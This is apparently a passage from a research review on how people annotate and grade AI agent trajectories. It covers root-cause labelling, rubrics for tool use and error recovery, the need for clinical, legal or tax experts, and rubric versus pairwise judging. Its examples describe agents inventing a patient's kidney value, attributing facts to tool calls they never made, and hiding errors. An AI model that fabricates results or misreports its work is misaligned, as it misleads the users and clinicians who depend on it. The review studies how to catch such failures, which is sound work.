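In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the root-cause step in failed runs of coding agents. They annotated about 3,300 trajectories themselves. Each annotator took a set of tasks and all the runs at those tasks, which came from 15 combinations of model and agent software. Comparing these runs helped the annotator learn the task and recognise recurring mistakes. The annotators also had the task description, a reference solution and access to the environment the agent had worked in.

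The annotators first labelled each step by its stage of work: checking the environment, installing software, inspecting the code, changing it or verifying the change. For a failed run, they started from the failing test and found the step that had produced the error. They then traced the error back through the earlier decisions that had led to it, until the preceding steps contained no error or the cause was unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. Li and colleagues call the earliest faulty decision in this chain, the root cause, the "error critical step". The annotators also gave it a type, such as an edit in the wrong place, a wrong hypothesis or a misread test result.

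In the antibiotic case, the standard dose in trajectory B would be wrong if the patient's kidneys worked poorly. The annotator would start from the wrong dose in step 3 and trace it to the invented kidney value in step 2. The agent did not cause the database error in step 1, so the chain would end at step 2. If the database had failed because the agent mistyped the patient's number, an annotator might well trace the chain back to step 1 instead.

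This procedure doesn't apply to the original trajectory B, because its answer was right and there is no failure to trace. In successful runs, Li and colleagues marked only redundant steps and steps that the agent later reversed or replaced. The step where the agent invented the kidney value is neither, so it would go unmarked. This matters less in programming, where a test usually exposes anything the agent made up, than in tasks where a lucky guess looks the same as a checked fact.

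Two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the trajectories and reached a kappa of 0.73 on the root-cause step. That is good agreement on a difficult judgement, but Shen and colleagues' restart experiment is a reason to doubt that every marked step caused the failure. Li and colleagues let annotators check ambiguous cases in the environment, but their procedure doesn't include restarting the agent. Before annotating, they also removed 1,425 runs that had timed out, which probably left them with fewer examples of agents stuck in loops.

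### Criteria for reasoning

The main test of an agent's reasoning is whether the tool results support it. Under Wang and colleagues' planning rubric, an agent commits a critical failure if it attributes a fact to a tool that didn't return it, or claims to have used a tool it never called. An annotator can often check this without knowing the subject, by searching the results for each fact the agent relies on. The user's statements may need checking too. Fan and colleagues describe an agent that accepted a user's claim it should have verified with a tool.

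The reasoning also has to stay consistent with the task as it changes. If a user lowers the budget halfway through planning a trip, an agent that keeps using the old figure is following an outdated plan, even if every booking request is valid. In a clinical task, the doctor might mention in a later message that the patient is allergic to penicillin. An annotator who checks each step only against the original request would not notice if the agent ignored the allergy.

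Teams differ on how much the agent's private reasoning should count. Nath and colleagues had annotators mark the thought separately, whereas Wang and colleagues' rubrics cover only behaviour that the user can see, even though the judges also receive the agent's thoughts. For example, an agent might think "the kidneys are normal", check the hospital record anyway and correctly report the value it finds. Nath and colleagues' annotators could mark the thought as incorrect, but Wang and colleagues' rubrics would not penalise it.

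In their prompt for model judges, Fan and colleagues allow a step with a false statement to score 0 instead of −1 if the agent never relies on the mistake. For example, if the clinical agent gets the name of the patient's ward wrong and never uses it, the step could still be neutral. The annotator has to read on to see whether the mistake matters later, so this is another rule that partly depends on hindsight.

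### Criteria for tool choice

An agent can pick the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong arguments, make a call it doesn't need or misread the result. Nath and colleagues separated these faults when they sorted failed runs by cause, using GPT-4 Turbo rather than human annotators. In the antibiotic case, the agent might search the pharmacy's stock list for a kidney result, request the result for the wrong patient, request it again after receiving it, or read a low value as normal. An annotator needs some medical knowledge to recognise the misread value, and needs to know how the tools work to recognise the other three errors.

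Wang and colleagues count a tool call as redundant if an earlier call succeeded and returned the information, and the agent then calls the same tool with arguments that mean the same thing. Repeats after an error or at the user's request don't count. In one pair of runs, the agent has already added 5, 10 and 15 and used the total, 30, in an equation when the user asks what would happen if the total were 50. Both runs solve the new equation correctly, but in the rejected run the agent first adds 5, 10 and 15 again, so that run loses one point.

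Redundant calls were the main fault in more than half of the rejected planning runs, while the wrong tool or arguments accounted for 5.9% and fabrication for 3.8%. A reward model trained on these pairs would therefore be given far more examples of waste than of fabrication. That seems the wrong emphasis for a clinical agent, where inventing a result is much more dangerous than looking one up twice, though it may be fine for making a competent agent cheaper to run.

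Researchers also disagree about when an agent should use a tool. Nath and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to assume that the agent can't do simple arithmetic or convert units without a tool, and not to let the agent use a company's stock symbol from memory. Wang and colleagues instead cap an otherwise good run at 3 if the agent calls a tool when a direct answer would have been enough. An agent that remembers the standard antibiotic dose but looks it up anyway might follow the first set of rules and break the second. Looking up a drug dose is surely the better choice, so annotators need instructions that specify which facts an agent must check.

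### Criteria for error recovery

Wang and colleagues' recovery rubric covers whether the agent notices a setback, works out the cause from the tool's documentation and output, meaningfully changes its approach, and stays honest about the result. The table applies their categories to the database error in the antibiotic case. The percentages are shares of the rejected trajectories in the recovery family.

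| What the agent does after the error | Category | Typical score | Share of rejected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees from the error message that the patient's number lacks a digit, corrects it and tries again | Diagnose and fix | 4–5 | – |
| Looks for the value in the hospital record | Change of strategy | 4–5 | – |
| Keeps sending the same request | Blind retry | 2 | 27.2% |
| Writes that kidney function is normal | Fabrication | 1 | 22.2% |
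| Gives up without trying the hospital record | Premature surrender | 2 | 18.8% |
| Decides that the drug's name caused the error and changes that | Confused diagnosis | 2 | 18.4% |
| Recommends a dose without mentioning the error | Ignored error | Not specified | 13.4% |

These shares don't show how often agents make each mistake in ordinary use, because the researchers created some of the rejected runs themselves, for example by adding blind retries, premature surrenders or confused diagnoses after a tool error.

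Even with a detailed rubric, the judge has to decide how much a fault matters. In one rejected run, an agent with a drawing tool requested its picture and received a header with no image data. It repeated the request twice, although another tool could have returned the drawing as pixel values. The rubric assigns a blind-retry loop a score of 2, but the judge gave this run a 4 because the agent had completed the drawing, admitted that the image was incomplete and offered alternatives. A stricter judge could reasonably have given it a 2.

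Blind retries also need a clearer definition. If the laboratory database timed out, waiting a few seconds and sending the same request again would be sensible. Wang and colleagues' planning rubric allows a repeated call after an error, but their recovery rubric penalises a retry with no meaningful change, with no explicit exception for temporary faults. Fan and colleagues' instructions to model judges are a little more flexible, since the rating for repeating the same failed action only "typically" moves from 0 to −1. Annotators would probably agree more often if the guidelines specified how many identical retries are acceptable after a timeout.

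Annotators can find it equally hard to tell giving up too early from stopping at the right time. An agent that checks both sources, finds no kidney result and asks the doctor for a blood test has offered an honest alternative, which can earn the top score. If it had asked after the first error, it would have given up too early, because it still had an obvious source to check. The annotator must know which sources the agent could have tried to tell these cases apart.

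The teams also treat doubtful cases differently. When Li and colleagues' annotators couldn't decide about a step, such as a partly correct change to the code, they marked it incorrect and noted the ambiguity. Under Fan and colleagues' criteria, an action with an unclear effect gets 0. Combining the two datasets would train a model to treat similar steps as errors in some examples and as harmless in others.

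### What the interface has to show

The annotation tool Potato has a layout designed for agent trajectories. It shows the task and the agent's run, and divides the run into numbered cards with different colours for thoughts, actions and tool results. For agents that operate a website or a desktop, it can also show screenshots. Annotators can rate each action beside its card, highlight false statements in the text, and answer questions about the whole run, such as whether the agent succeeded and how efficient it was. Another layout shows two trajectories side by side.

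The interface can collapse long tool results, which makes a sixty-step run easier to navigate but hides the evidence annotators need to check the agent's claims. In trajectory B, the agent says "kidney function is normal", but the database result contains no kidney value. With that result collapsed, the claim looks like an ordinary summary of what the database returned. It would be safer to leave results open by default, or to require annotators to open any result the agent cites.

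Annotators also need information from outside the run. To judge tool choice, they need a list of the available tools. Wang and colleagues give their judges this list, along with each tool's description and the arguments it accepts. Annotators need the company's policy for customer-service tasks, and they may need the working environment itself to trace failures. Correct-and-continue needs the most elaborate interface, with editable fields for each part of a step and a live agent that can continue from the correction.

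Other information could bias the ratings. Potato can display the agent's name, its token count and the cost of the run. Cost is relevant to a question about efficiency, but an annotator who knows that a run came from a famous model may rate it more leniently. For side-by-side comparisons, it makes sense to hide the names and randomise which run appears on the left. Wang and colleagues similarly show each pair in both orders when they test model judges.

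The tool can also check the annotators. A project can begin with a training round, and the guide's example has five items, immediate feedback and a pass mark of 80%. Project managers can mix in trajectories with known labels to catch careless work, and the tool calculates Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as labels come in. These checks depend on someone labelling the known trajectories correctly. In the antibiotic case, that person would need to know when kidney function changes the dose.

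An interface could also reveal the run one step at a time, so that annotators rate each step before seeing the next. Correct-and-continue does this automatically, because the later steps don't exist yet. Rating step by step would reduce hindsight bias, but annotators would need a second pass to apply rules that depend on later events, such as whether the agent ever relied on a false statement.

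## Which judgements need a clinician, a lawyer or another domain expert?

A judgement needs a domain expert when the log doesn't contain the standard that the agent has to meet, for example when the annotator must decide whether a patient needed a test. Annotators without medical or legal knowledge can still spot an invented laboratory value or a wrong tool argument.

| What the annotator needs | Clinical task | Legal task | Tax task |
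|---|---|---|---|
| The log alone | Did a tool return the kidney value that the agent reports? | Does the quoted sentence appear in the judgment that the agent opened? | Does the income on the draft return match the wage statement? |
| Technical skill | Did the database request use the right patient field and date format? | Did the search syntax do what the agent intended? | Does the spreadsheet formula cover every transaction? |
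| Domain knowledge | Was this test indicated for this patient? | Is this case still good law, or has a later court overruled it? | Does the client face a deadline that nobody asked about? |

One step can raise all of these questions. In trajectory A of the antibiotic case, anyone can confirm that the hospital record returned a normal kidney value, and a technical annotator can confirm that the agent opened the right patient's record. A doctor might still object to the standard dose if that value was a creatinine level. Laboratories often use creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to judge kidney function, so a frail patient with little muscle can have a normal level despite poor kidney function. The doctor would want to know the patient's age and weight before accepting the dose.

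A careful non-expert could look up some of the answers in the bottom row. For example, legal databases flag cases that later courts have overruled, though the annotator has to know that this can happen. Other answers can't be looked up, such as whether a scan is worth the radiation for a particular patient.

### The deadline nobody asked about

Omissions are especially hard for non-experts to spot because nothing in the log looks wrong. In a tax example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, a client called Anna asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual US rules, sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna moved out in August 2024, and the agent correctly tells her that both dates qualify.

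A tax adviser would add that she can't put off the sale for long. If she sells at the end of August 2027, the five-year window begins at the end of August 2022 and still contains two years of residence. If she sells later, it contains less, and she could lose the exclusion. None of the five attempts by OpenAI's Astra included this deadline, while all five by Anthropic's Opus did.

Reading the whole trajectory might not help a lay annotator here, since every date and calculation in it could be correct. In another task, a client assumes that a company operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows its crews working in five states. A lay annotator might well notice the five states, but wouldn't know that working there can create tax obligations.

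Surge AI puts the expertise into the grading criteria. Tax professionals wrote the 50 assignments, the expected outcomes and the criteria, and each task then went through three layers of expert review. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, which cover the calculations, the supporting evidence, the important issues and the finished work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

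Once an expert has written a criterion such as "warns that the exclusion could lapse after August 2027", almost anyone can check an answer against it. But the criterion catches only an omission that the expert foresaw. (Surge AI sells expert-made data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that experts matter. The example is convincing anyway, because a reader can check the arithmetic.)

### A technical check, then a clinical one

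*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a medical benchmark that separates technical checking from clinical checking. Each of its 107 tasks pairs a question about a medical image or report with a reference trajectory, a worked example of how to reach the answer with tools. The tools read text in an image, describe the whole image or one region of it, search the web and do arithmetic. Each reference trajectory uses two to four tool calls. The annotators checked and corrected model answers to the tasks rather than choosing between runs.

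A language model drafted each trajectory. The prompt gave it the correct answer and required it to end with that answer word for word, which led to some strange drafts. In one, the model had to find the magnification of a tissue image. It made four tool calls, none of which returned a magnification, and then answered "100×". A reviewer could reject this draft without medical training.

Technical annotators worked on the drafts first. Researchers, graduate students and clinicians built the dataset, so the technical annotators presumably came from the first two groups. They checked that each call used an available tool with valid arguments, ran the whole chain, and removed steps that were redundant or likely to break. For example, some drafts included a step to draw a box around part of a scan before checking the veins for a blood clot. The box added nothing to the diagnosis, and a badly placed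 one could ruin the later steps.

Clinicians then checked whether the image was good enough to interpret, whether the question was realistic, whether the trajectory followed a plausible diagnostic workflow, and whether the evidence supported the answer. They could add missing diagnostic steps, remove unsafe assumptions and correct overconfident conclusions.

Two published cases show what clinical review changed. For a tissue image with panels labelled "Naive", "Th1" and "Th2", the original answer placed the tissue in the proximal colon. The clinical reviewers removed that detail because the image alone doesn't show it, so the new answer refers only to gut mucosal tissue. In the other case, a chart compared ways of detecting cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, using labels such as "H&E" and "CK-18". The draft identified the laboratory methods directly from the labels. After feedback from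 the clinicians, the annotators added a web search to establish what the labels meant, then moved the search so that the agent read the chart first.

The finished trajectories still contain mistakes. The final answer about the chart names the Southern blot, a technique for detecting DNA, but the term appears in none of the printed tool results. In another example, the tool output describes a neck scan with a round airway in the centre, while the reference answer calls the scan coronal, meaning a vertical slice that separates front from back. A vertical slice would normally show the windpipe lengthwise. A round airway suggests a horizontal slice, so either the description or the answer is probably wrong. Anyone could have caught the first problem by searching the log, and the second required only basic anatomy, yet both examples passed both reviews.

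It is also unclear how much the clinicians agreed. Ashraf and colleagues rightly had several of them judge a sample of tasks independently before settling their differences. Their appendix on agreement describes this procedure but gives no agreement figure, and the paper doesn't give the number of clinicians.

The agreement figures in that appendix instead compare a clinician with an LLM judge. The clinician scored 144 runs by four models on 36 tasks, judging whether the reasoning followed a sound clinical workflow, used the available evidence and covered the necessary findings. The average score was 28.5 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 37.9. Ashraf and colleagues then compared how the clinician and the LLM judge ranked the four models, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

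| What the clinician and the LLM judge scored | Rank correlation across four models |
|---|---|
| Sound clinical workflow | 1.00 |
| Coverage of necessary findings | 0.40 |
| Use of evidence | 0.20 |
| All three combined | 0.60 |

Four models are too few for the rankings to tell us much. Of the 24 possible orders, 5 would give a correlation of 0.60 or higher, so a judge that ranked the models at random would do this well about one time in five. Even the perfect score for workflow would occur by chance one time in 24. The clinician also gave workflow much higher scores, averaging 31 against about 13 from the LLM judge, although the judge's scores covered all 107 tasks. Ashraf and colleagues had no matching scores for individual runs, so they couldn't check whether the clinician and the judge objected to the same ones.

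MedCTA shows how clinical knowledge can be reused without asking a clinician to read every run. When agents attempted the tasks alone, 58.3% of first failures were errors in the format or handling of tool calls, and 41.6% were choices of the wrong tool. A program can find nearly all of these by comparing the run with the reference trajectory, which clinicians have already checked. As with any reference solution, a run that takes a different but sound route can lose marks unless someone has listed the alternative tools in advance.

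### Clinicians looking for the first mistake

In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026), clinicians did something closer to step-level labelling. Three certified clinicians each reviewed 50 trajectories from agents diagnosing hospital patients with pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). All three had experience of clinical decision-making and knew these conditions. The trajectories had three to eight steps and included both right and wrong diagnoses.

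The study also tested GLEAN, an automated verifier. At each step, GLEAN uses a language model to check whether the agent's action fits a published clinical guideline. It then combines the results into a probability that the final diagnosis is correct. The clinicians saw this probability and a measure of its uncertainty next to the agent's observations, reasoning and actions.

For each trajectory, they answered four questions:

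- At which step did the agent first make a diagnostic error, if it made one?
- At which step did it make the key correct decision, if there was one?
- How easy was it to use the scores to understand the agent's reliability, from 1 to 5?
- How useful was the verifier for reviewing this trajectory, from 1 to 5?

The clinicians rated the scores 4.36 on average for ease of interpretation and 4.12 for usefulness. They rated GLEAN's overall usefulness at 4.67, which is the average of three ratings of 5, 5 and 4. Their agreement on identifying diagnostic errors was good, with a kappa of 0.78.

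This kappa is some of the best evidence that clinicians can agree on where a diagnostic agent goes wrong, but it may be inflated. All three clinicians saw the same confidence scores, and a sudden drop would have drawn them to the same step. One comment was that the scores "were useful to know where to review". That helps a tool meant to save clinicians time, but it makes it harder to measure whether they would have found the error independently. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparison group that worked without the scores, so readers can't separate the clinicians' agreement from the verifier's influence. They also don't report whether the clinicians were faster or more accurate with GLEAN than without it.

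### Who the experts are

In papers on agent trajectories, the annotators often come from computing. Fan and colleagues used computer science graduates, and Pisupati and colleagues used data scientists. This is the right background for judging coding agents, because software is the domain. *Failure as a Process* (2026) is a large example, with 1,794 coding trajectories and more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two human annotators read each complete trajectory and decided the final labels.

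Step labels in a medical dataset don't necessarily come from clinicians. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) calculates them by comparing the scores of trajectories that diverge at one step and treating the difference as that step's contribution. A step is a "key driver" if it contributes at least 0.05 and the trajectory's answer closely matches the correct one. It is "detrimental" if it lowers the score by more than 0.02. A step that doesn't change the score in a trajectory with the right answer is "effective", whether or not a doctor would have taken it.

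The meaning of "legal expert" also varies. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether language models can assess compliance with AI regulation, the six experts who reviewed excerpts of technical documentation included law students and law graduates as well as qualified lawyers. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) was stricter and used seven licensed Korean lawyers. They read model-written reasoning on 44 legal problems and checked whether the model had covered each of 300 issues and predicted the right conclusion for it. This is close to judging an agent's process, but the lawyers rated written reasoning rather than a record of tool calls and results, and they were not asked for an overall preference.

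People with legal training have rated long trajectories in at least one study. *LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulated Chinese civil cases from the first consultation to the appeal, with language models playing the clients, lawyers and judges. The study collected 18,992 ratings from 217 people with a legal background, who judged whether the simulation followed legal procedure and whether the characters behaved consistently. The ratings therefore measured how realistic the case was, not how well the lawyer agent served its client. Because 73% of the ratings were 9 or 10 out of 10, they leave little room to distinguish good trajectories from better ones.

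When clinicians and lawyers state preferences, they tend to compare finished work. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), three general practitioners with four to five years' experience judged pairs of answers to questions about medical images, and the 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) also rated outputs. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark in which models produce second opinions from several medical specialties, physicians also judged part of the process. They scored the specialists' reasoning, their opinions and the panel's conclusion separately. None of these clinicians or lawyers chose between two complete agent trajectories.

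### Can good instructions replace expertise?

One argument for doing without experts is that professions have already written down much of what an annotator needs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a small language model as the annotator. They measured how often the verifier scored a correct diagnostic run above an incorrect one (chance is 50%). It did so about 63% of the time with an empty guideline, 76% with a short abstract of the guideline and 86% with the detailed text. The model was the same each time, so the gain came from the instructions. Human annotators without medical training might benefit in a similar way, though they might also misunderstand the guideline. The three medical conditions were also well suited to the method, since all of them have detailed guidelines.

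*Beyond Case Law* (2026) suggests the same for legal questions. Two of the researchers marked answers to questions about statutes and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. According to the paper, they didn't need specialised legal expertise because they had the official answer and the relevant legal documents. This is plausible, but their agreement with each other doesn't show that lawyers would have given the same marks.

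In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10. The paper then tested, for each expert, whether that expert or an ensemble of LLM judges came closer to the average score of the other two experts. The ensemble came closer on 34, 36 and 37 of the 50 answers. This is strong evidence that an expert isn't always needed to mark an exam. The comparison slightly favoured the ensemble, however, because combining several judges smooths out their individual quirks, whereas each expert's scores came from one person.

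In other cases, good instructions weren't enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark language models' written answers to the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears public procurement appeals. Although its prompt included the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, GPT-4o consistently gave higher scores than the examining committee did. It praised the answers' use of legal provisions and flow of argument, but largely overlooked legal and logical weaknesses that the committee pointed out. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do much better.

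Newer judges can have a similar problem. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.649. The experts tended to focus on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the model relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference and often missed errors of context or errors on points the reference didn't cover. For example, an answer could name the right antibiotic, matching the reference, but wrongly add that the patient can safely drink alcohol with it. A lay annotator whose reference answer lists only the antibiotic would have no reason to mark that answer incorrect.

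The need for experts also depends on the criterion. *AI Consilium* cites research that found high agreement between LLM judges and people on summaries of clinical notes, a fairly constrained task. It also cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped only a little. It therefore makes sense to choose raters for each criterion instead of declaring a whole medical task suitable or unsuitable for non-experts.

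Direct comparisons between experts and lay people are less informative than they appear. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five licensed physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers to patients' questions, 30 from each of three chatbots. The lay people rated all three chatbots favourably, with little difference between them. But the physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and possible harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. The study shows that an answer's appeal to patients can't replace a medical assessment, but it doesn't show that lay people would miss the errors if they had a guideline and were told to look for them.

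Much of this disagreement comes from differences in when experts contribute. The annotators in *Beyond Case Law* did not need legal training because somebody had already written the official answers. Surge AI's criteria and MedCTA's reference trajectories work in the same way. This approach suits a fixed set of tasks, where one expert's work can be reused across thousands of runs. It works less well for an agent in ordinary use, where each patient or client is new and nobody has prepared an answer.

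This is harder for trajectories than for exam answers because a sixty-step run, unlike an exam question, doesn't have a limited number of points to cover. An annotator without domain knowledge can still mark invented values, failed calls and broken arguments first, then give the remaining steps to an expert. The annotator can't hand over only the steps that look suspicious, because Anna's missing deadline would have looked suspicious only to a tax professional.

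An agent can score well on a checklist of court procedure and still score poorly on its rulings. In *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025), agents acted as judges in simulated Chinese courts. A language model checked whether each agent completed the required actions at every stage of the hearing, which takes no legal judgement once someone has written the list. In civil cases, GPT-4o scored 87.0 out of 100 on this check but 28.5 on a comparison of its rulings with those of the real courts.

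## Should experts compare two candidates or score one against a rubric?

An expert can check one piece of work against a written list of criteria, or read two pieces and choose the better one. A tax adviser with a rubric would mark whether an answer warns Anna about her 2027 deadline. An adviser comparing two answers would probably prefer the one with the warning, but the label would record only which answer they chose.

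The main advantage of a rubric is that it records the reason for a score. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) argues that rubrics should be the default in legal assessment because other people can then check the standard, how the grader applied it and the final decision. Developers can also reuse a rubric on the next agent without collecting new comparisons. Rubrics can also make graders more consistent. In one German mock exam that Nagl cites, grades were spread over 5.25 points on an 18-point scale among graders without a point scheme, and over 2.94 points among a different group with one.

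Raters find it easier to compare two candidates than to score one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. A harsh marker and a lenient one may give the same essay very different grades and still agree that it is better than another. Comparison may also capture qualities that experts recognise but can't list in advance. A senior lawyer might find one brief more persuasive than another but be unable to write a criterion that separates them.

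### A direct test with 51 lawyers

*JudgmentBench* tested both methods with the same group of 51 practising lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief or revising an indemnification clause. The lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven took part through their law firms' pro bono programmes, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, and other legal experts reviewed them.

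The researchers needed answers whose order of quality they knew in advance, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write them at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". For each level, they told it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to show. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with the rubric or compared the three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

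| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect, 0 is no relationship) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate: how often the higher-level answer came out ahead (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparison is nearly perfect and the rubrics are almost useless when measured by rank correlation, but the gap in win rate is only 13 percentage points. The measures differ so much because the win rate counts each judgement separately, whereas the rank correlation pools all the judgements on a task before checking the order.

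Pooling judgments from many graders turns the modest advantage of comparisons into a large one. Each pair of levels received about 17 preferences per task. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The pooled preferences did about this well, ordering two levels correctly on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair. Pooled rubric scores did so on only 53% to 60%. Adding graders would improve the rubric results only if average scores are higher for the better answer. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, more graders will make its scores more precise but won't correct that error.

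The pooled result matters more for ranking a few systems with many raters. The win rate matters more for training data, where often only one or two people judge each pair. By that measure, a third of the lawyers' preferences went against the intended order. Some of those lawyers may have been right, since the levels were close by design. When the researchers checked the levels with GPT-5.4, it chose the higher of two neighbouring levels only 67% to 69% of the time.

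### How much of the advantage was length?

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer answer was the one meant to be better, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly.

To test this, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the original had been shorter. The share of comparisons in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

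Suppose that length adds L points to the excellent answer's win rate when it is longer and takes away L points when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length was associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57% of the time, not much more than the 54.2% for rubrics. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody corrected the rubric scores for length and the follow-up left out comparisons between good and intermediate answers. The estimate is also rough, since the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

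Preferring a longer answer is sometimes justified, since a longer legal answer may cover an exception that a shorter one misses. The rewritten answers may also have gained useful content as they grew. But an agent trained on preferences like these will probably learn to write at length, whether or not the extra words help.

Comparison had a smaller advantage over rubrics among the most senior lawyers. Those with at least 20 years' experience had a win rate of 55.7% with comparison and 50.6% with rubrics, while those with four to seven years had 74.3% and 55.5%. This doesn't fit the idea that comparison works mainly by drawing on unspoken expertise, since the most senior lawyers should then have gained the most from it. But there were only seven of them, so this is weak evidence at best.

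The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the differences between the answers. When the researchers compared two answers from different levels, both received the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria concerned one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, but most of these were about completeness. Such a rubric could easily miss a difference in judgement or nuance. Nagl adds that real answers often differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are good at detecting.

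Nagl reviews a study of four US law-school exams that had a different result. GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts using each professor's own rubric, and its grades followed the professor's closely. Comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubric did no better. The grader was a model, not a lawyer, but the study suggests that a rubric can work as well as comparison when the person who sets the standard writes it. *JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence for comparison as a quick way to order similar answers, but much weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

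### What goes into an expert rubric

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put far more work into making the rubrics in *LexRubric* distinguish better answers from worse ones. Their benchmark has 649 questions on Chinese law and 12,337 criteria. The annotators were legal practitioners and PhD students who had passed the national bar exam. For each question, they wrote a reference answer, then a list of yes-or-no criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Each criterion was supposed to test only one thing. Several experts drafted criteria independently before combining them into a final rubric.

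The researchers then used each rubric to score answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes. If the smaller models beat the larger ones, or all three scored about the same, they treated the rubric as suspect. An AI system proposed repairs, which legal experts had to approve. The researchers dropped questions whose rubrics still didn't separate the answers, and 649 of the 872 annotated questions remain. Such testing might have improved the rubrics in *JudgmentBench*. But it assumes that the larger model usually gives the better answer, so it could also discard a sound rubric when the smaller model was right.

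In one published example, three creditors have a claim on a car: a repairer holding it until the bill is paid, a lender with a registered mortgage, and another lender who took it as a pledge. The model put them in the right order and earned 26 points, including 10 for the order. Another criterion required it to state that the repairer comes first and cite Article 456 of the Civil Code, and the model got no points for it because it didn't cite the article. This criterion tests two things at once, which the guidelines forbid, so even under a carefully built rubric, an answer can be denied credit for something it got right.

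Medical rubrics also have a length problem. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 141 physicians build 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored the answers. These met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven language models averaged between 40% and 52%, even though the researchers had removed cases that earlier models answered easily.

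These scores don't show that the models are better doctors. GPT-5.1 graded the models while people graded the physicians, and physicians probably leave out points that a colleague would take for granted. A list of 30 criteria gives higher scores to answers that include more relevant points, so rubrics can favour length, as comparisons can. Some benchmarks correct for this. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to clinicians' questions against physician-written rubrics.

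Benchmarks also differ in how they combine the criteria. Chen and colleagues add up weighted points, so an answer can offset a serious error by doing well on other criteria. Zheng and colleagues weight all 30 criteria equally, which they acknowledge doesn't reflect how dangerous different errors are. Their main score gives no credit until an answer meets 10 criteria, roughly the physicians' average. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also uses, tests agents that work with electronic health records. It is the strictest, because an agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. In the antibiotic case, an agent that invented a kidney value might lose a few points under the first rule, miss one criterion in 30 under the second, and fail the whole case under the third if a checkpoint covered the error.

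Scoring against a rubric still leaves room for dispute over the weights and over whether an answer meets a criterion. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the medical benchmark HealthBench because people chose its criteria and weights without explaining why one point mattered more than another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a given criterion in 22.5% of cases, mostly when the answer was borderline.

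### What changes with trajectories

The lawyers and physicians in these studies rated finished answers, not the steps an agent took to produce them. Comparing two candidates has fewer advantages when experts rate trajectories.

Speed may be the first advantage that comparison loses with agent trajectories. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared three answers in all three possible pairs, so they needed to read only one new answer for the second pair and none for the third. If every pair is new, a comparison requires two full readings and a rubric score requires one. At the 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory in Pisupati and colleagues' study, reading a pair would take 40 minutes, and the annotator would have to remember the first agent's steps while judging the second.

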